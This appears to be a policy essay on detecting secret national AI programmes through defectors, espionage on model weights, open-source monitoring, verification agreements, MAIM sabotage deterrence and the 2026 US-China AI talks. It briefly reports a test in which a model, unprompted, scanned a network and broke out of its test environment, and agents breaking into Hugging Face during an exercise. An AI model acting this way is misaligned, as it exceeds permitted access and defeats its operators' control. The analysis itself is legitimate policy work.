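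Western officials had suspected a hidden programme for a decade. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet military had a biological research facility. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, which can spread anthrax, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The outbreak was therefore an ambiguous sign, and even those who read it correctly learned little from it about the size of the programme. Pasechnik could supply names, places and purposes. American and British inspectors then visited Soviet laboratories in the early 1990s and concluded that the work was a covert weapons programme.

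The case shows how much a defector can reveal, but also how long a state may have to wait for one. Biopreparat had operated for 15 years before Pasechnik left. If its staff averaged 35,000, they had worked about 525,000 person-years by then, so the rate of decisive defections was roughly one per 500,000 person-years. A simple model gives the chance that somebody exposes a programme:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

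where p is the chance that one person exposes it in a given year, N is the number of people and T is the number of years. The table uses the Biopreparat rate and one 100 times higher, for programmes that last three years.

| Number of people | One exposure per 500,000 person-years | One exposure per 5,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | About 19% | Nearly 100% |
| 200 | About 0.1% | About 11% |
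| 20 | About 0.01% | About 1% |

A rate based on one defector is very uncertain, and the higher rate may suit AI better. Many Biopreparat employees knew only their own part of the work and few Soviet scientists could travel freely, whereas AI researchers change employers, attend the same conferences and know one another. The model also treats each person's decision to talk as independent, but a scandal or a dispute over safety could prompt several people to talk at once. Still, even if the rates in the table are badly wrong, a programme with far fewer people has far fewer chances to leak.

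An AI programme might need few people. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers and administrators. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 contributors. A software programme that uses existing data centres does not need to build factories, and many of the data centres' staff would not know what the chips were computing.

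Even fewer people could prove what they knew. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories would not require direct access to the most advanced model's weights. An employee without that access could still describe the programme to a journalist or a foreign government, but would find it harder to convince them. A leaker who brought a copy of the model, or its answers to a set of test problems, would be easier to believe than most defectors, because others could check the claim.

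AI agents could shrink the staff further. If they eventually let 20 people do the work of 200, the chance of a leak would fall about tenfold. Agents also have no families abroad or careers, and they will not defect.

But agents could expose a programme in other ways. Perrigo describes a test in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* in which OpenAI asked a model to retrieve text from a piece of software that failed to start because of a bug. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found a weakness in the machine it was running on, and broke out of its test environment to get the text. If an agent in a secret laboratory reached an outside network in a similar way, it might leave traces its operators never intended.

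### What a spy could take

Most leaks describe a programme, but if a spy copies the model's weights, the spy's government can run the model and measure what it can do instead of guessing from budgets or buildings. DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights take up about 0.7 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. According to AI Frontiers, copying even the largest models would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access to the files.

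The public knows little about how well the laboratories prevent this. In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published the results of a year-long investigation, which Perrigo summarises. The firm's researchers visited a data centre with former special forces members who specialise in espionage, and interviewed officials, operators and laboratory staff. They concluded that security had improved somewhat but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". They also heard of one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a major US company's AI data centre.

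Much of this evidence is anonymous, and the published version omits the technical details, so outsiders can't check it. A former OpenAI researcher told the firm about two vulnerabilities through which a state could have stolen model weights. Someone had reported one of them on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI responded that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practices. The general conclusion is still plausible, because criminal groups have stolen data from Nvidia, and a major intelligence service has far more resources than those groups.

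RAND's study, as AI Frontiers describes it, sets out five levels of security. The lowest protects against amateur hackers, while the highest has to withstand state organisations with 1,000 or more specialists, which may spend years recruiting insiders, tampering with hardware and attacking networks at the same time. Nevo thinks a secret project would need the highest level if it had to protect its work from a capable rival with its own AI project, such as China.

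One side's success at espionage is a poor guide to what the other side knows. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Yet the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before its first test in August 1953, as Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. A government that finds it easy to steal models from private companies may still keep its own well hidden.

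Stealing a model also spreads the capability that the spy was sent to investigate. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviet Union needed four years to test a bomb, because it had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. A state with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them, so it could discover a rival's powerful cyber model and acquire it on the same day. It would then have reason to keep the theft secret, and other countries would face two states with the hidden capability instead of one.

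Stolen notes and plans are less reliable than stolen model weights. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but they were wrong, and Holloway reports that Soviet scientists worked on an unsuccessful design until early 1954. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the project, feared that some of the stolen information was disinformation. A government can test a stolen model by running it, whereas a stolen description of a new training method might require an expensive experiment to check.

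Even a genuine model would be evidence only of what a rival had on one date, not of how the rival was using it or how good the next version was. The government that stole it might also struggle to convince anyone else. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, was not allowed to share the British reports with other scientists. A modern intelligence service could have similar reasons not to show its allies how it knew about a rival's breakthrough.

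### Piecing together the public record

Much of the evidence about a foreign AI programme may be available to anyone who reads the right language and knows where to look. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), by a team at CSET, proposed a "watchboard" to collect this evidence and find out who in China was taking which steps towards general AI, meaning software that works across many kinds of task.

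The starting point was a database of organisations, scientists and the links between them, such as joint papers. Analysts would choose 100 to 200 keywords, including the names of selected scientists. Software would regularly search the database, large collections of academic papers, news and websites for these keywords, then alert the analysts to anything new. The list of warning signs includes the movement of known researchers, concentrations of computing power, unusual purchases, secret programmes, and the "disappearance" of important scientists or lines of research. The CSET team thought that 11 people, most of them Chinese linguists, could run a useful service.

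Two early trials gave mixed results. A project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University ended in 2011, and a later worldwide survey of general AI programmes dropped the university. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, it found a new AI institute there, 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent, and 46 with Huawei. The university was apparently returning to the subject, but the team found no major programme. The case also shows that a research project may disappear from view because it has closed rather than become secret.

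In Wuhan, the team missed a much larger development. Wuhan University's School of Information Management had published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other organisation in 2015 and ranked second in 2020. A scientist at another university in the city won a $10.2 million grant to map the brain, nearly 90 times the average for similar projects, but the team treated it as an outlier. The team also missed the opening of a public AI computing centre in May 2021. None of this was secret, and the team blamed the lack of a robust monitoring system for the oversight. But a system that flagged every unusual grant would also produce many false leads.

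The keywords are another weakness. The 2022 list includes "mind uploading" and "artificial emotion" but not "language model" or "transformer". Four months after its publication, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models became the main focus of the field. Hannas and colleagues expected to revise the list and asked outside experts to help. But analysts can search only for ideas they already consider important, so a watchboard is least likely to detect a new method that nobody outside the programme has thought of.

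A larger team could read more, but it would need people able to judge what they read. Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, argued in testimony to the US House science committee that the US government lacked this skill when DeepSeek's R1 appeared. The government's first reaction relied on the company's own account of its models. He compared the surprise over R1 with the one in 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which showed that US officials had misjudged what China's factories could make.

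Fist proposed a permanent technical team to predict what unreleased foreign models could do, using published research, code, available weights and indirect clues. The team would also interpret chip specifications and combine the knowledge of intelligence agencies and US AI developers. The developers could be especially useful, because someone who has already tried a method in private may recognise its importance in a rival's paper. Fist wanted to recruit people who had worked on the largest models. Many of them are in their twenties, whereas the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45. He suggested putting the team in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which can hire more flexibly and pay more than many agencies.

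The government has since adopted part of this idea. In June 2025 it renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess foreign as well as American AI. That September the centre published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, in which the best US model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The tests gave officials an independent measurement in place of the developer's claims. But DeepSeek's R1 had been public for eight months by then, and evaluators can't test a model that its developer keeps private.

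Inferring the existence of a private model from public ones is much harder. If a company's public model performed far better than the company's known computing power could explain, it might have learned from a stronger model that the company had not released. But the company might have better methods or have trained its model on the outputs of a foreign one, as OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek did when training R1. An analyst would need other evidence, such as a purchase or an insider's account, to choose between these explanations.

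### Ultra, and the programmes missing from the record

During the Second World War, British codebreakers read large numbers of German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra. By early 1945, around 9,000 people worked at the codebreakers' headquarters at Bletchley Park and its outstations. Germany did not discover the codebreaking during the war, and most of the British public first heard of it in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a retired intelligence officer, published a memoir.

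Ultra resembles a software advantage more closely than a bomb does. It let the Allies use existing ships and aircraft better, and each success had another possible explanation. When German submarines failed to find convoys, their commanders could blame radar, spies or bad luck. German investigators examined Enigma's security several times and concluded that the enemy could not be reading it regularly. Codebreakers did not normally publish their work, so there was no sudden drop in publications to notice.

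The secrecy around Bletchley Park's codebreaking was less complete than it looks. John Cairncross, who worked there for a time, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. According to Peierls's review, he was almost certainly also the Soviets' source for the Maud Report. Germany, however, lost the war without learning the secret. Polish and French accounts of the attack on Enigma appeared a few years before Winterbotham's, but attracted little attention in Britain.

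We know about Ultra because someone eventually disclosed it. Programmes that stayed secret are missing from the historical record, so the known cases probably make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Suppose ten of 20 hidden programmes became known, six of them through defectors. A historian who could study only those ten would conclude that defectors exposed 60% of hidden programmes, when the true figure was 30%. Historians can't correct for this because they don't know how many programmes stayed secret.

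Tests that other countries can detect usually limit such secrecy, as happened with the Soviet atomic bomb, but an AI model may never need a test of that kind. In the late 1940s the United States had little information about the Soviet project, and estimates of when it would succeed differed widely. American monitoring detected the first test in August 1949, which the Soviet Union had not announced. Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret if the monitoring system had not been ready in time.

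### What negotiated access would add

All of these methods depend on a rival's mistakes, someone's willingness to talk, or what a laboratory chooses to publish. An agreement could instead give outsiders a right to information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a framework in which states would declare their large-scale AI work. Inspectors would check that the declared work was what the state claimed, that it accounted for all the use of known data centres, and that there were no large undeclared collections of chips. The paper describes six layers of checks, largely independent of one another.

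| Layer | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A protected record of what each chip has done | Many chips are not secure enough, and states may distrust the supplier |
| Devices on the network | A comparison of the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | A check that declared work adds up to the total computing used | Inspectors would need trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
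| Whistleblower programmes | A protected way for staff to report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | A chance to find contradictions between accounts | Some people can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Information that a state can collect without the other's consent | Other countries may be unable to verify it |

The first three would reveal much more than the power measurements described earlier. If they worked, inspectors could establish which models, data and code a data centre had used, and test them under rules that protected trade secrets. But the paper's authors warn that a determined state could probably get round these three until developers solve substantial technical problems. They based their findings on existing research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials in working data centres.

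The other three could begin sooner, although experts disagree about how well they would work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes and interviews unclear, a more cautious judgement than Scher and Thiergart's. The Biopreparat case supports the more cautious view, since tens of thousands of employees kept quiet for 15 years. But they had no safe way to report the programme, and inspectors had no right to question them. An agreement that provided both might have exposed it earlier.

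Checks that rely on staff would weaken if AI took over most of the research, because fewer people would know enough to report or reveal anything. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could design AI systems to refuse work that violates an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The state that trains a model would also have to let others confirm that it had built in the refusal and not removed it.

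Some physical checks need no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check whether anyone moves the chips. Another proposal would limit how much data can flow in or out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

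An agreement would also make a refusal to answer questions more informative. Today a laboratory can refuse to describe its work without giving anyone much reason to suspect it. If a state had promised to answer inspectors' questions and then refused, other parties could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as they do under nuclear agreements. The government might still have an innocent reason, such as protecting military secrets, but it would have to defend its refusal, which no government has to do now.

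Even full access would leave important gaps, because the six layers are designed for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A training run like DeepSeek V3's might fall close to that limit, and the much smaller step from V3 to R1 would fall below it. Running a finished model can take far fewer chips, perhaps ten for the simulated cyberattack described earlier. An agreement that covered activity that small would require monitoring a large part of the ordinary economy.

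A rule can also fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone obeys it. Inspectors might confirm that a model stayed below agreed limits on training compute or test scores, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whether such limits prevent the danger as a separate question. States would also probably try to exclude their classified military networks from inspection. A government could then train a model in a declared data centre with inspectors present, copy the weights to a military network and use them there for work that inspectors had no right to see.

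## What does poor visibility do to decisions about a rival?

A government may have to respond to a rival's AI programme long before any agreement lets it inspect that programme. It may soon face an opponent with a decisive advantage if it does nothing, but an attack may wreck an ordinary business and start a conflict. The best-known proposal for managing this choice is MAIM, or deterrence by the threat of sabotage.

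### What a state has to see for MAIM to work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major power would accept a rival's sole possession of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and governments that expect this have a reason not to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

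The proposed responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes and wider hostilities. Almost every step depends on information about the rival.

| Step | What the state has to see |
|---|---|
| Discover the project | That it exists and who runs it |
| Judge the danger | Its purpose and how close it is to success |
| Sabotage it | Which sites, systems or people it depends on |
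| Decide whether to escalate | Whether the sabotage caused a delay, and how long a delay |
| Threaten something other than AI | Less about the project's location, but still its purpose and progress |

Nuclear deterrence is less demanding than MAIM because a state retaliates against an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM it acts on a forecast of what a project will become. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) themselves call this preemption in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare it with US efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

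Some senior US officials doubted that the Soviet Union had ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, even after British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples from the first Soviet test on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, their doubts lasted until they saw further intelligence. The essay's author expects no equivalent of those filters for detecting superintelligence.

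### Four problems of observation, and a red line nobody can watch

In an AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM's observability problem, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could see enough of the other's progress. Chips and data centres are misleading measures of progress, as DeepSeek's case suggests. Progress may also come in bursts, and a laboratory could use a breakthrough before its rivals understand what has happened. A government with alarming but incomplete evidence could wait for more or attack immediately. If each side expects to be attacked once it looks close to success, both have a reason to strike first.

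Development is also spread across many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen US laboratories working on the most advanced models, some at several sites, plus others in allied countries. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily because security at US companies is lax. US agencies can study the models that Chinese companies release, but would probably find it much harder to infiltrate the companies. One government could therefore see much more of its rival's work than the other, and the one that saw less would have more reason to fear the worst.

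His last objection is that spying can cause escalation. A state could use the same stolen files to monitor a rival's project or to catch up with it, and the rival can't tell which it intends. A state that feared sabotage might also spread false information to seem further behind than it is. If the other side discovered the deception, it would trust later reassurances even less.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach the dangerous outcome without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Two require the rivals to be able and willing to carry out their threat. The last two require the threatened harm to outweigh the gain, and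 the state to take such harm into account.

MAIM's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. MIRI objects that by then it would be almost too late to respond, and that developers approach this point gradually. For example, Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026 without passing an obvious trigger for sabotage.

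Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. It proposes earlier red lines, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders could monitor more easily. These red lines would delay some of the benefits of AI, and they would help against a software-driven breakout only if they covered existing large sites.

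### How MAIM's defenders answer

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but attribute this to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that MAIM should make mistakes less likely by adding an agreed ladder of responses, discussions of red lines and eventually inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that states would see each other's progress clearly enough to use the ladder correctly.

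They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. But a government would notice at once if its power grid failed, while it might not notice a rival's laboratory handing its research over to AI. Even if vagueness about where a line lies may strengthen deterrence, not knowing whether a rival has crossed it weakens deterrence.

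Hendrycks and Khoja add that early acts of sabotage could show a rival that it has gone too far. An open cyberattack might do that, but covert sabotage would be a poor message. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a developer that blamed its own equipment would learn nothing about a foreign government's limits. The superintelligence paper itself notes that the unpredictability of training provides cover for many attacks.

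They say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reaches a similar conclusion about China watching the United States. China might miss an extremely fast acceleration in AI research, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. If the acceleration took months to years, China would probably notice in time.

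Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, acknowledges that a large algorithmic breakthrough could cause a sudden jump and take China by surprise, though he thinks this would be unusual given how steady progress has been. That steadiness is moderately reassuring, but outsiders have measured it mostly on models that developers chose to release or describe. His argument is also about China observing the US, which is easier than the reverse if Arnold is right about security at US companies. Finally, it concerns a lead large enough to overturn the balance of power. A smaller advantage, such as a much better cyber tool, could arrive without months of visible acceleration.

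Delaney observes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could have accurate intelligence about US progress and still misjudge it. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay US development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its proponents predict. The numbers are personal judgements, and he treats the three steps as largely independent.

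### When would it pay to act on a suspicion?

A simple calculation shows what a government's choice depends on. Let p be the probability that a suspected breakout is real, C the cost of sabotaging a harmless programme, and L the loss from failing to stop a real breakout. Assume at first that sabotage always works and that the rival does not retaliate. Sabotage then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Sabotage is the cheaper choice when:

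p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or slightly under 5%. The analyst in the opening example put the chance of a breakout at 5% before seeing any evidence, which is already above the formula's threshold for an attack.

The assumed stakes matter more here than the evidence. In that example, a common but ambiguous sign could move the estimate only to about 7% or 1.3%, while changing L from twice C to 100 times C moves the threshold from 33% to 1%. Nobody can measure L, because no state has carried out a breakout of this kind. An official who believes a missed breakout means permanent subjugation will consider almost any suspicion enough to act on, while one who expects a temporary military disadvantage will want much better proof.

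A low threshold also produces many mistakes. Across the 2,000 illustrative cases described earlier, a government that attacked whenever it saw the ambiguous sign would hit 90 breakouts and 1,140 harmless programmes, or nearly 13 harmless programmes for every breakout. Under the formula, this is still better than never attacking. The false alarms would add a loss of 1,140C and the ten missed breakouts 200C, for a total of 1,340C, compared with 2,000C if the government ignored all 100 breakouts.

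Retaliation changes the result. If it raised the cost of a false alarm from C to 5C, the threshold would rise from about 5% to 20%. But a rival might retaliate even when the suspicion was correct, so the cost of retaliation, R, belongs on both sides of the comparison. Sabotage may also prevent only a share, s, of the loss. The condition then becomes:

p > (C + R) / (C + sL)

L is 20C throughout the table. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence would need to raise an initial probability of 5% to the threshold.

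| Assumptions | Sabotage pays above | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation, all of the loss prevented | 5% | None |
| No retaliation, half of the loss prevented | 9% | 1.9 |
| Retaliation costs 4C, all of the loss prevented | 24% | 6 |
| Retaliation costs 4C, half of the loss prevented | 45% | 16 |
| Retaliation costs 10C, half of the loss prevented | Never | No evidence is enough |

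If retaliation causes a loss of 4C, attacking on the ambiguous sign would lead to a total loss of 6,260C across the 2,000 cases even if sabotage always worked, more than three times the loss from never attacking. The ambiguous sign has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The distinctive sign has a ratio of 9, which would justify action in the third row but not in the fourth.

It is realistic to assume that sabotage would only partly succeed. Developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the sabotage, according to MIRI's essay. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the essay's author had seen, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development but never stopped it, though he calls this a limited sample.

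Sabotage could provoke severe retaliation. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a victim might treat an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. A government could discourage sabotage by threatening a harsh response, but the threat would protect a data centre behind a real breakout as well as a harmless one.

A government can usually postpone an attack without ruling it out, and whether it should depends on the disputed speed of a takeoff. Suppose it puts the probability of a breakout at 7% and expects no retaliation. It could wait three months for an independent sign as informative as the distinctive one, and attack only if the sign appeared. Attacking immediately has an expected loss of 0.93C. Waiting has an expected loss of about 0.23C if a breakout has no chance of finishing in that time, and the loss rises by 0.13C for every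 ten percentage points of that chance. Waiting is therefore better unless a real breakout has more than about a 55% chance of finishing within three months. It would usually be right to wait if a takeoff lasted a year or more, and wrong if it lasted weeks. Any retaliation would strengthen the case for waiting.

### Responses that need less certainty

Some precautions are worthwhile even if the suspicion is probably wrong. Suppose that repairing weaknesses in a country's own networks costs a tenth as much as a false alarm and would prevent a quarter of the loss from a real breakout. The repairs would then be worthwhile if the probability of a breakout were above 0.1/(0.25 × 20), or 2%, and they give a rival little reason to retaliate. Delaney also suggests drawing up contingency plans, which is inexpensive and gives leaders more options without committing them to an attack.

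Hardening can reduce the loss itself. Delaney points out that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, so even an early superintelligence might fail to disarm them. If such measures cut L from 20C to 5C, the threshold for sabotage in the simplest case would rise from about 5% to 17%, making a government less likely to attack on weak evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build fortified data centres, because even rumours of them could suggest a bid for dominance. Moving a data centre underground could also make construction take three to five times as long. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity as an option for people who favour MAIM, since it would let rivals see more and might make missile strikes less likely. But it would also make models easier for criminals and rival states to steal.

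Talks and mutual disclosure are meant to improve the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. If 90% of ordinary AI programmes could pass an inspection and only 10% of breakouts could, a pass would reduce a 5% suspicion of a breakout to about 0.6%. That is well below every threshold in the table, but the verification methods that might achieve it are still immature. Delaney recommends research on them whatever one thinks of MAIM.

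Uncertainty about a rival can also discourage an attack. According to a Modern War Institute article on nuclear forces, doubts about the balance could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying, but could also make a first strike less attractive. A state that doesn't know what its rival has can't be confident that an attack would succeed.

### What the US-China talks have produced

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that after a summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side.

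A US-China channel for AI incidents could prevent some false alarms. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Like New York's rule on reporting incidents, the channel would help much less with a secret model that works as planned.

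The details were still missing two months later. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. 华尔街见闻's Chinese commentary *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* predicted that the November round would discuss a common scale of risk, deadlines for notification and which information to share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

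On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods could help each government interpret the other's published results, but they would not reveal the results of tests on unreleased models.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account mentioned human control of AI but named no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans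 in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the next round of AI talks between China and the US would take place on 27 November. By 4 December there appeared to be no public report that the round had happened or of what it had produced. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but have not publicly committed to disclosing anything about their military or unreleased models.

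Defence officials from both countries also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, including faster exchange of information. UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制* reports that the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Fifteen months later the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have rarely used it since.
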